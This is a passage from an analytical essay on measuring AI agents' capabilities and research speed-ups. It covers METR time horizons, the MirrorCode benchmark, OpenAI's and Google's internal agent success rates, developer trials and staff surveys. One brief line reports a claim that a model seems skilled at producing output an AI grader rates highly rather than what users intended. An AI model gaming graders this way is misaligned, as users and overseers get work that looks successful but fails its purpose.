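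A jump from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier for a model than a jump from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both are tenfold increases. The two statisticians tested their curves on tasks left out of the fit, and the curves predicted success better than a version of METR's method on all 12 measures they used. Most of the gain came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For some of these models, the new estimates fell outside METR's original confidence intervals.

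METR's trend holds after the correction. The new analysis also produced a general ability score for each model, which doesn't depend on converting difficulty into time. After rescaling, these scores were almost identical to METR's published horizons. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of how able models are at software tasks, though its labels in hours should not be taken too literally.

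This matters for extending the chart because, as Nguyen and Fithian point out, nothing guarantees a steady relationship between length and difficulty for tasks longer than those METR has. If difficulty barely rises between 30 and 300 hours, for example, a small improvement could let a model finish tasks across that whole range, and its horizon would seem to jump. If difficulty rises steeply there, the horizon could stall even as the model keeps improving. The data from shorter tasks cannot show which will happen.

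The method also works better for software than for some other kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied it to areas including self-driving and using a computer's graphical interface, and found similar exponential growth but very different horizons. For understanding videos, however, the time a task takes a human poorly predicted whether AI would succeed. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude, so a single number for "AI's time horizon" applies only to a particular set of tasks.

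### MirrorCode and weeks-long programming tasks

One way to test agents on longer tasks is to stop timing how long people take and choose projects whose results are easy to check. In April, *MirrorCode* (Rein, 2026) announced such a benchmark, which METR funded and developed with Epoch AI. Each task asks an agent to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. The new version must produce exactly the same output as the original on a series of tests, some of which the agent never sees while it works.

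The 25 programs include command-line utilities, bioinformatics tools, programming language interpreters, and encryption and compression software. The agents have no internet access. According to Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, many software benchmarks allow only $1–10 of computing per task, even for tasks that would take a person weeks. MirrorCode's limits are much higher. A single run of one of its largest tasks cost $2,600, and the agent worked for 19 days without human help.

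In Epoch AI's main example, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with more than 40 commands and about 16,000 lines of code. The agent took 14 hours and cost $251. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best versions failed only one of 2,001 tests, on a rarely used command for editing dates, so strictly speaking the agent did not solve the task.

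The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Opus 4.7 scored 56%, the highest of the models tested, but that every model failed on the most complex programs. Epoch AI estimates that the hardest ones would take a person months. For its current leaderboard, Epoch AI leaves out the smallest programs and runs agents on the other 15, each in two programming languages. An agent gets three attempts at each of these 30 tasks, with up to seven days and 10 billion tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) per attempt.

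These results can be consistent with a 12-hour time horizon, because METR's curve is shallow enough to predict occasional success on much longer tasks. In April, Epoch AI reported that Opus 4.6 had also rebuilt a 16,000-line program. If this would take a person 2 to 17 weeks at 40 hours a week, METR's curve, with the slope of 2/3 used above, gives Opus 4.6 a 6–22% chance of success. With a constant failure rate, the chance would be at most 1%.

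MirrorCode tasks are also unusually well specified. The original program determines the correct output, so the agent never has to decide what is worth building. The METR contributor said in the reply to the "bigger boat" post that the benchmark had turned out to be less representative than METR's existing tasks. It therefore cannot simply fill the gap at the top of the time-horizon chart.

The models may also have memorized some of the programs, since all the originals are open source and their code was probably in the training data. Epoch AI screened for signs of memorization and found that agents rebuilt several programs that showed none and failed to rebuild some that did. Memorization therefore doesn't seem to explain most of the results, but Epoch AI can't rule out that it helped. Three of the 25 programs are held back as a private test, which should stop developers from training on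 those tasks.

MirrorCode shows that agents can finish some projects that would take a person weeks, if the goal is exact and a machine can check the result. The estimates of how long a person would take are too rough to turn this into a time horizon. For gotree alone, the highest estimate is more than eight times the lowest.

### METR's measurements since May 2026

METR added no more models to its original chart after Mythos in May. By August, it listed Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a published horizon. People who want a horizon for newer models have to infer it from other benchmarks. Naam cites an estimate by Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, that the most powerful models can do tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Todd based the estimate on Anthropic's internal capability index, so it assumes that the old relationship between index scores and horizons still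 holds.

In July, METR tried measuring money instead of time. Its "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which a person and an agent achieve the same improvement. On smaller budgets, the agent achieves more for the money. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the first test, on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR estimated that each further 1% reduction took a person about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

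Six models then tried to improve on a recent record, spending up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5.5 made the training about 1% faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5% faster, while the apparent gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were noise. The expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. Paying humans $3,300 would buy an estimated improvement of only about 1.3%, so even the best agent was good value only for small gains. METR calls the estimate of human cost very uncertain. The contest has already recorded 82 improvements, so few easy ones probably remain.

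METR published its larger revision on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, and others that are more open-ended. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report by MIT Technology Review, some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding.

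Two of the new tests involve such judgment. In one, models designed AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who graded them considered none useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology* with Arvind Narayanan, welcomed the more creative tests and said the results did not surprise him. These tests address Witkin's complaint about unrealistic tasks more directly than another set of long coding problems would. But they require people to decide what counts as good work, a difficulty that automatic scoring avoids.

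## Whether benchmark task lengths hold in real research work

Benchmark tasks have clear instructions and automatic tests, but a researcher's request to an agent may have neither. It may also involve code that only a few people understand. OpenAI and Google have begun to publish how often their agents succeed at requests from their own staff, and the rates are far lower than the agents' time horizons on benchmarks would suggest.

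### OpenAI's two reports

OpenAI released its first figures in September 2026 and an update in November. The September figures come from sessions in which members of its research organization used coding agents. OpenAI counts managers and infrastructure builders as researchers, and its records cover most of their agent use. It grouped tasks by the estimated time a person would need and used an AI agent to judge which ones had succeeded. It left out tasks with uncertain outcomes and any point on its trend chart with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

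Success rates generally rose from January to July, but those rates included tasks where a person had stepped in to help. The main figures in the November update count only tasks that agents finished on their own. OpenAI estimates that from March to October, unaided success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that OpenAI used an updated method for this comparison, so the November figures are not a direct continuation of the September ones.

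The unaided rate leaves out a lot of useful work that agents did with some help. OpenAI said in September that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one intervention. If that was also true of the March tasks in the new data, agents succeeded at more than 26% of them with or without help, over twice the unaided rate.

Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. The table shows unaided success rates for August to October, drawn from OpenAI's summary, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and a Russian news story, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The broad categories of communication, analysis and research infrastructure may overlap with the narrower ones.

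| Kind of work | Success without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs for problems | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing the software that runs finished models | 25% |

Part of this spread may come from task length, since answering a question usually takes less time than writing software. Even so, an agent that can watch a training run much more reliably than it can start one is better at some parts of research than others. Almost none of these figures cover choosing what to research. In September, OpenAI reported that high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of what its agents wrote.

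### Google and Anthropic

According to Naam, Google DeepMind published a chart much like OpenAI's when it released its Gemini 4 Argon model in October, but for only one period. The chart therefore shows a level of success but no trend. The accompanying safety report, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, though some components are becoming automated with people still involved. In a piece also titled *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi points out that this assessment of automation inside the company is new.

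Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its research work in August. That figure and OpenAI's 46% don't show which company has the better agents, because they measure different things. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), Anthropic's index weights tasks by human working time, and Claude supplies some of the ratings. Claude "leads" a task if it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision, so an agent that needed two corrections could lead a task at Anthropic and fail the same task by OpenAI's November standard. Anthropic's percentage is also a share of all its research work, while OpenAI's is a share of the tasks that researchers chose to delegate.

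### Naam's comparison

Ramez Naam uses the OpenAI and Google charts to estimate 80% horizons for real work of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. He uses the same models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate that METR's benchmark would give horizons of about 8.8 hours for OpenAI and 6.2 hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long. The original *AI 2027* scenario overestimates real task lengths by more than 100 times, though Naam credits it with warning that benchmark times and real times could differ a lot.

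OpenAI's headline figures provide a rough check on Naam's figure. If the two October rates apply at the middle of their ranges, about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the curve METR uses has a slope of 0.66 when drawn through those points, close to the 2/3 used above for Claude Opus 4.6. It gives a 50% horizon of 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. The exact match with Naam's figure is partly luck, because he adjusted OpenAI's number upward and this calculation leaves it unchanged, but he does not seem to have misread the chart.

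The benchmark side of the comparison is less certain. METR's longest published 80% horizon is 3.1 hours, for Claude Mythos Preview in May. That is about 12 times Naam's figure for OpenAI. The remaining factor of almost three comes from using index scores to extend the benchmark to newer models.

Naam may also be comparing the best model with a mixture of models. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI lists a shift to more expensive models as one possible reason its spending on agents is rising. If researchers were still switching to the strongest models in the autumn, the October success rates include some tasks done by weaker ones.

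### Whose hours

METR's times are for skilled people who are new to the code. Naam accepts that an expert could be ten times faster, which would shrink his 33-fold gap to 3.3-fold. METR found a 5-to-18-fold difference between contractors and its own staff, which would shrink the gap to between 1.8-fold and 6.6-fold.

At 50% success, the difference in expertise could explain the whole gap between the two estimates. The OpenAI figures give a horizon of about 2.2 hours, and Benjamin Todd's benchmark-based estimate for the strongest models was 30 to 40 hours. Todd's figure is probably a 50% horizon, because it is about four times Naam's 8.8 hours, and METR's 50% horizons are usually at least four times as long as its 80% ones. If so, Todd's estimate is 14 to 18 times the OpenAI horizon, which is near the top of METR's range.

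All this assumes that OpenAI's estimates are for someone who knows the code. In that case, a task of two to four hours at OpenAI would be a task of 10 to 72 hours on METR's scale. If the estimates are for a capable outsider, OpenAI and METR already measure hours the same way, and no correction is needed. How to interpret the 46% depends heavily on which kind of person the estimates refer to.

### Impossible and vague requests

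METR tries to remove broken tasks from its benchmark, but a researcher can easily ask an agent for something that no one could do. The file may be missing, or the bug may be in a system the agent cannot reach. A few such requests have a surprisingly large effect on an 80% horizon. If a share *u* of requests is impossible and METR's curve describes the rest, the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time is

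*t*₈₀ = *h* × ((0.2 − *u*) / 0.8)^(1/*β*),

where *h* is the 50% horizon on possible tasks and *β* is the slope. The table takes a 50% horizon of 16 hours and a slope of 2/3.

| Share of requests that are impossible | Measured 80% horizon |
|---|---|
| None | 2 hours |
| 5% | 78 minutes |
| 10% | 42 minutes |
| 15% | 15 minutes |
| 20% or more | None at any length |

The agent is equally able in every row. When 15% of requests are impossible, it has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Because the curve is so shallow, it reaches that rate only on very short tasks. Among the narrow task types that OpenAI reported, monitoring training runs had the highest success rate, at 79%. An 80% threshold is therefore close to the most that agents currently achieve on any kind of real work.

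Naam raised OpenAI's figure to 16 minutes to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and for faults in the tools that agents use, so applying the full correction again would double-count it. He says the remaining uncertainty doesn't change any of his overall conclusions much. But the table shows that if the share he assumed is five percentage points too low, the size of the gap could change by a factor of two or more. A 50% horizon is a safer basis for comparison, because the same 15% of impossible requests would shorten it by only about 40%.

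Vague requests deserve different treatment, because working out what a request means is part of the job. A good colleague asks for clarification or makes a sensible guess. Some of the newest models are weak at this. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi writes that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wants. METR's benchmark would mostly miss this weakness because its instructions are clear. Excusing every failure on an ambiguous request would therefore hide a real difference between benchmarks and research.

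### What people delegate

OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents as the agents improved. As The Rundown AI notes, better models and better choices about what to delegate could therefore both explain the rise from 23% to 46%.

A change in the mix of tasks can have a large effect on agents' average success rate. Suppose a quarter of the tasks a team delegates involve monitoring training runs, where agents succeed 79% of the time, and the rest involve writing software to run finished models, where they succeed 25% of the time. The average is 38.5%. If the team then splits its requests evenly between the two, the average rises to 52% even though the agents haven't improved. Sorting tasks by length removes only some of this effect, because two tasks that would each take a person three hours can still be of different kinds.

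The mix of agent use at OpenAI did change. According to the September report, the main use in January was writing research and infrastructure code. By August, every category had grown, especially technical help and monitoring. These are the two narrow task types with the highest success rates in the November figures, so their growth probably raised the average success rate.

But OpenAI also says that researchers were handing over longer and higher-level tasks. Researchers who trust an agent with a three-hour task may leave out instructions they would have written in the spring, or choose a harder problem that would take a person the same time. That would lower the measured success rate and hide some of the improvement. The published figures are not enough to tell which effect was larger.

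Testing agents on a fixed set of real requests would settle much of this. OpenAI could take a few hundred tasks from March, restore the code to its state at the time and run October's agents on them, so that neither the mix nor the difficulty of the tasks would change. METR's benchmark also holds its tasks fixed, which is its main advantage over data from daily use.

### Errors by the classifier

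A classifier that makes mistakes in both directions pulls measured success rates toward the middle. Suppose it wrongly passes 10% of failures and wrongly fails 10% of successes. If agents truly succeed 45% of the time, the measured success rate is 46%, but if they truly succeed 80% of the time, it is only 74%. The true rate has to reach 87.5% before the measured rate reaches 80%. With a slope of 2/3, this makes the measured 80% horizon less than half its true length.

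Errors in estimating how long tasks take humans have a similar effect. If some six-hour tasks are labeled as one-hour tasks, and vice versa, the two groups look more alike than they are. This flattens the curve and shortens the 80% horizon. METR has this problem too, but mainly with its longest tasks.

These errors would make Naam's gap look too large, but a classifier that accepts flawed work would make it look too small. TechRadar reports that tasks that appear complete at OpenAI can contain mistakes that take a lot of human work to correct. thezvi adds that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user intended. OpenAI's classifier is an AI grader. Excluding uncertain outcomes, as OpenAI did in September, could also make agents look better if those were more often failures.

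Errors in AI-generated research can survive until publication. On October 6, OpenAI released a set of mathematics manuscripts from an internal model. The next day it withdrew three because a sign error undermined one argument and the work that depended on it, and it revised 14 others, The Rundown AI reports. Many of the proofs came with formal versions, which a computer can check line by line. Few software changes or experiment plans can be checked as thoroughly.

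### A gap in level and a gap in growth

Most of the problems so far concern the level of agents' ability. If these problems stay constant, agents' performance on real work only lags their benchmark performance by a fixed number of months.

A gap is more serious if task lengths grow more slowly in real work than on benchmarks, because the delay between the two then keeps increasing. The table starts from Naam's figure of 16 minutes at OpenAI and the benchmark-based estimate of 8.8 hours, on the assumption that the benchmark horizon keeps doubling every four months.

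| Doubling time in real work | Gap after one year | Time to reach 8.8 hours | Time to reach a working month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 33 times | 20 months | 3 years |
| 5 months | 50 times | 25 months | 4 years |
| 7 months | 80 times | 35 months | 5 years |
| 19 months | 170 times | 8 years | 15 years |

If agents need an 80% horizon of a month before they can automate research, the first row gives a date around 2030 and the last row gives one after 2040. Naam's claim about growth therefore affects the date much more than his factor of 33 does. He finds that the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than either the benchmark trend or *AI 2027* implied.

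OpenAI's headline figures partly support him. Drawing METR's curve through the March rates as well as the October ones gives the following estimates.

| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

In real work, the length of tasks that agents can complete with 50% success grew nearly as fast as in recent benchmark trends, but the length they can complete with 80% success barely grew. Taken at face value, this means that agents became much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable at short ones.

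The 50% result is much more trustworthy than the 80% result. The October curve crosses 50% at 2.2 hours, inside the range of the data, but reaches 80% at 16 minutes, far below the shortest task in either group. If agents had succeeded at 33% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks in October instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes and the doubling time would be under eight months. At 37%, the 80% horizon would be about 10 minutes, so it would have shrunk since March. The 50% horizon stays between 2.1 and 2.3 hours in all these cases.

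A simpler comparison uses the success rates directly, without a curve. Agents succeeded on 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October, compared with 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks in March. If the two sets of tasks were otherwise similar, the length of task that agents complete about a quarter of the time more than doubled in those seven months. That is at least as fast as the long-run trend on METR's benchmark, a doubling about every seven months.

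Naam's own estimate of growth uses more of OpenAI's data, including its month-by-month rates for several task lengths, so it should be better than a curve through two points. But the four months from June to October are only long enough for one doubling at the benchmark's recent pace, and a small change in what researchers ask for could hide it. In the table of impossible requests, raising their share from 5% to 10% cuts the 80% horizon from 78 minutes to 42, which cancels almost a full doubling. OpenAI says its researchers were delegating more ambitious work over the year, so a change of this size is plausible.

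Naam could still be right. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as with choosing a new research direction, according to Newsroom America's summary of MIT Technology Review. Developers could therefore keep improving agents much faster on checkable tasks than on other tasks, which would widen the gap between benchmarks and real work.

The evidence that agents handle shorter tasks in real work than on benchmarks is much stronger than the evidence that task lengths grow more slowly there. OpenAI's and Google's agents clearly cannot complete eight-hour tasks for the companies' own researchers with 80% reliability, whatever the right correction for expertise. The most robust figures point to task lengths doubling about every five months in real work. This is a little slower than the benchmark's recent pace, but a change in the mix of tasks could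 easily account for the difference.

### Work that people have to judge

A classifier decides whether a task in OpenAI's data counts as a success, but researchers can use the agent's result only if they trust it. In interviews, OpenAI staff still criticized their agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop", according to The Rundown AI. TechRadar also lists software quality and experiment planning among the agents' weaknesses.

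METR found that maintainers, the people responsible for a program's code, would reject many changes that pass automated tests. Benchmark tests usually check only whether the code produces the right output, so a change can pass and still be hard to read, lack documentation or break the project's conventions.

Rejections limit a horizon the same way impossible requests do. If maintainers accepted only 70% of the changes that passed the tests, an agent could never reach 80% success by their standard, even on a one-minute fix. Its 50% horizon would also be shorter, but it would keep doubling at the same rate as long as maintainers kept rejecting the same share of changes. It would double faster if agents learned to write cleaner code, and slower if longer changes gave maintainers more to object to.

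In research, people also have to decide whether a result was worth having. In the November tests by Kinniment and colleagues, for example, METR's researchers considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. A score of zero is a poor guide to the pace of improvement, because nobody can calculate a doubling time from it. The next models could score zero again, or they could produce the first useful evaluation within months.

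## How much AI speeds up developers and researchers

An agent that completes half of a researcher's requests saves time only if writing instructions, checking results and fixing mistakes takes less time than doing the work without it. The most direct way to measure the net gain is to randomly assign access to AI. METR has run two such trials, both with open-source programmers and 2025 models. Evidence about AI company staff is more recent, but it comes from surveys, code counts and spending, which are much easier to misread.

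### Two randomized trials

In METR's first trial, from February to June 2025, 16 experienced developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own open-source projects. METR then randomly decided which tasks they could use AI for. Otherwise, developers would have used AI mainly on tasks that suited it, and the time saved because those tasks were easier would have looked like an effect of AI.

Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the developers believed it had made them about 20% faster. The slowdown is now mostly of historical interest because the models were from the era of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a time horizon of about an hour. The developers' mistake about their own speed still matters because most later estimates of uplift rely on people's impressions.

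METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. It published the results in February (METR, 2026). The last column of the table converts the change in time into a change in speed.

| Trial | Developers | Time with AI | Confidence interval | Speed with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer | 0.84 times |
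| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer | 1.22 times |
| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer | 1.04 times |

Both intervals from the second trial include zero, so the raw results are consistent with no speed-up. METR nevertheless thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than the estimates, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30–50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to risk having to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

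A trial can miss most of the time AI saves if developers leave out the few tasks that AI speeds up most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand, and AI cuts the time by 10% on seven of them and by 80% on the other three. AI saves 31% of the time across all ten, but if the developer submits only the first seven, the measured saving is 10%.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers pickier. One developer finished none of the tasks METR had assigned to be done without AI. Others found it hard to say how long a task had taken, because they worked on something else while the agent ran. METR concluded that the trial did not reliably measure the size of the speed-up, though it still says its data suggest a material one.

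The refusals are some evidence that AI had become useful, since developers were turning down paid work. But people may dislike working without AI for reasons other than speed. One participant compared it to walking across a city after getting used to Uber. The developers in early 2025 also thought well of tools that were slowing them down.

METR has suggested several ways to fix the study design, such as giving everyone the same fixed tasks, running shorter experiments at higher pay, or randomizing AI access by developer instead of by task. The last option would stop developers from holding back tasks, but it would make it even harder to recruit people who depend on AI. There is not yet a good randomized estimate of how much the agents of 2026 speed up developers.

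### Speed and value

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 129 academics and PhD students. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median answers to three questions about the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times.

Speed and value can differ because AI changes which tasks people choose to do. Suppose a researcher spends 36 hours of a 40-hour week on ordinary work without AI, and the other four building four data dashboards with an agent. Each dashboard would take 20 hours by hand, so the week's output would take 116 hours without AI, a speed-up of 2.9 times. But if each dashboard is worth only as much as two hours of ordinary work, the week's output is worth 44 hours of ordinary work, or 1.1 times the value of an ordinary week. Value is what matters for AI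 progress, but people find it harder to estimate than speed.

METR therefore asked about value in several ways, including how many months respondents would have needed to deliver equally valuable work without AI, and how many copies of themselves, all working without AI, an employer would need to replace them. The answers were moderately consistent with each other, but that doesn't show they were accurate. METR examined the seven respondents who gave at least two answers of ten times or more. It could see published work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

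METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. They know about the 2025 trial, so they may have corrected for the usual overconfidence, or overcorrected. The sample is also far from random, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

Respondents thought AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, and they expected this to rise to 2.5 times by March 2027. The 1.3 figure is doubtful because METR's trial was finding at the time that AI slowed developers down. The survey covered different people and measured a different quantity, so the comparison is loose, but it gives some reason to discount the figure of 2 for March 2026 as well.

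### Anthropic's staff surveys

Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 used a survey of 16 employees as its main evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research. The central question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Even a perfect answer would be little help in estimating how much AI speeds up research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* points out that AI could greatly speed up progress by doing all the coding, experiments and analysis while people still chose the direction.

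METR also criticized the survey itself. The lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so Anthropic could not distinguish an employee who saw no chance from one who saw a 45% chance. Anthropic told employees in the introduction that it would use their answers to help decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level. Five employees initially gave an answer other than "unlikely", and Anthropic asked only those five to clarify. According to Anthropic, the five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or became more pessimistic on reflection.

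One of the five never directly answered the question, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. METR still agreed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but mostly because of evidence from outside the survey. The survey's flaws would tend to make the model look less capable than it was, whereas the developers in METR's trial had overestimated how much AI helped them. Outsiders therefore can't correct employees' opinions for a single predictable bias.

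Anthropic's later polls did cover productivity. A Slack poll of 130 people for Mythos Preview in the spring produced the figure of about 4 times. Greenblatt doubted this figure. In Redwood Research's April post, he guessed that AI was as useful as making all of Anthropic's researchers 1.55 times faster, or 1.75 times for research engineering alone. He thought well-informed employees who had considered the question carefully would give a figure closer to 1.5 than 4.

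The self-reported figure of about 12 times from October was double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express. METR treated these answers, which also came partly from Slack polls, as very weak evidence.

The developers in the 2025 trial overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.4 (1.2 / 0.84). If Anthropic's staff overestimated by the same factor, the true figure would be about 8, which is still very large. But the error may have grown as the models improved. METR suspects that employees base their answers on how long their current tasks would take without AI, including tasks they would never have bothered to do by hand, such as building another dashboard. This would inflate their answers more as AI makes such tasks easier.

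The rise from 4 to 12 is therefore better evidence that agents became more useful than of how useful they are.

### Agent hours and spending

OpenAI measures its use of agents in "agent-workdays", each equal to eight hours of continuous work by one agent. By October, the company's researchers were using 5.7 agent-workdays per person per calendar day, up from 0.5 in May. At peak times, more than two-thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once, and over a tenth ran at least 16, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*.

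Agent-workdays measure effort, and extra effort may achieve very little. If OpenAI switched to a model that took twice as long to do the same tasks, its agent-workdays would double even though it did no more research. Sixteen agents can also spend their time on slightly different versions of the same idea.

Spending has risen even faster. The table shows daily use per researcher, valued at the prices OpenAI charges its customers. The figures for August come from OpenAI, and those for later months come from TechRadar.

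| Researcher | Mid-August | September | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | Over $600 | $1,500 | $2,400 |
| 90th percentile | Over $7,000 | $11,000 | $23,000 |

Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* fits exponential growth to the company's data. At list price, $2,400 a day comes to $600,000 over a year of 250 working days, and OpenAI would presumably not spend that much on agents it didn't find useful. But OpenAI's real cost is lower than its list price, and a researcher who doesn't pay for agents has little reason to save them for valuable work. Spending shows how much OpenAI is willing to invest in agents, and that investment could turn out badly.

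One of OpenAI's measures comes closer to measuring an outcome. Researchers now post less often in an internal support channel for technical problems, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where those questions have gone. Attendance also dropped at several teams' troubleshooting office hours, and one team stopped holding them. This suggests that agents have replaced some human help, which saves time for both the researchers and the people who helped them, but these declines don't measure how much time either group saves.

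### What OpenAI's researchers would give up

OpenAI also asked 101 members of its research organization what they would give up for three months to keep access to frontier coding agents. The median answer was up to 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power.

These answers imply a smaller uplift than the Slack polls do. If a team would do equally well with 60% of its people and agents as with everyone and no agents, the agents make each person worth

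1 / 0.6 ≈ 1.7

people without them. Someone who believed that agents made colleagues 12 times as productive should be willing to give up more than 90% of the team.

The answer about compute points the same way. In Greenblatt's rule of thumb, research speed varies with compute to the power 0.45, so losing 30% of compute would leave 0.7^0.45 ≈ 85% of the speed. Agents that just make up for this loss speed up research by a factor of about 1.17, which corresponds to an uplift to labor of

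1.17^(1/0.55) ≈ 1.3.

The true uplift could be higher for several reasons. Colleagues know things that agents don't, and people may not want to give up colleagues, even hypothetically. Some may also have assumed that they could fall back on older agents, in which case their answers would reflect only how much better the newest ones are. OpenAI also did not take anything away, so nobody experienced the consequences of their choice.

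A smaller poll found more enthusiasm. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports that 27 of 28 researchers would rather have the newest internal model than a mid-career engineer plus a model from 2024. If such an engineer were as useful as the researcher, this would imply an uplift of more than 2x over the 2024 model. A newly hired engineer is probably less useful than an established colleague, so the two polls may not contradict each other.

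### From eight times the code to twice the research

Kwa's analysis of Anthropic's code is the most careful attempt to estimate uplift from an activity measure. Compared with 2021–2024, the average contributor merged 2.5 times as much code in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times as much in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times as much in the second. METR (2026) cautions that code output is difficult to translate into research productivity. Kwa tries to make that translation with a production function, an economist's formula for how much output a set of inputs yields.

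The simplest version is the Cobb–Douglas function,

*Y* = *C*^*β* × *N*^(1−*β*),

where *Y* is research output, *C* is the amount of code, *N* is the amount of everything else a researcher does, such as thinking and planning, and *β* is the share of time that researchers spent on code before AI. Extra code always helps in this model, but each addition helps less than the one before. If code rises by a factor *M* and everything else stays the same, output rises by *M*^*β*. With *M* = 8 and *β* = 0.5, that gives the uplift of 2.8 mentioned earlier.

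The opposite assumption is that research needs code and other work in fixed proportions, much as a pair of shoes needs one left and one right. Measuring both inputs relative to their level before AI,

*Y* = min(*C*, *N*).

If AI did all the coding instantly, a researcher who used to spend half their time coding could do twice as much of their other work. Their output would at most double, so they would have no reason to write more than twice as much code. Writing eight times as much would be useful only if they could also do eight times as much thinking.

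Kwa infers that fixed proportions can't describe Anthropic, because its staff did write eight times as much. He then considers a family of models that covers the ground between the two, with a parameter *σ* for how easily more code can make up for less of the other work. At *σ* = 0 the proportions are fixed, and at *σ* = 1 the model is Cobb–Douglas. If AI makes each hour of coding *g* times as productive, the uplift *U* and the rise in code *M* are

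*U* = [*β* × *g*^(*σ*−1) + (1 − *β*)]^(1/(*σ*−1)) and *M* = *g*^*σ* / *U*^(*σ*−1).

Setting *M* to 8 gives the results in the table.

| *σ* | Coding speed-up per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 times | 3.5% | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.9 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.1 |

The uplift is nearly the same whether code is a poor or a good substitute for other work. If it is a poor substitute, researchers spend little time coding, so they could have produced eight times as much code only if AI made coding extraordinarily fast, which frees nearly all their coding time for other work. If it is a good substitute, they spend almost the whole day coding, and a modest speed-up is enough to explain the eightfold increase. Anthropic could narrow the range by publishing how much time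 its researchers now spend coding.

Kwa also accounts for the possibility that AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code. In a typical case, coding time used to be split evenly between the two, and AI makes unimportant code 23 times faster to write and important code 2.8 times faster. The uplift is then 2.5, and it stays between 2.3 and 2.7 for the splits he considers plausible.

### Whether each line is worth as much as before

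All these models treat a line of code from 2026 as equivalent to a similar line from 2023, but AI may write longer code for the same purpose. In METR's first trial, developers added an estimated 1.83 times as many lines when they could use AI, with a range of 1.22 to 2.57. Dividing Anthropic's figure by 1.83 leaves a real increase of 4.4 times, and Kwa's model with two kinds of code then gives an uplift of 1.8 to 2.1.

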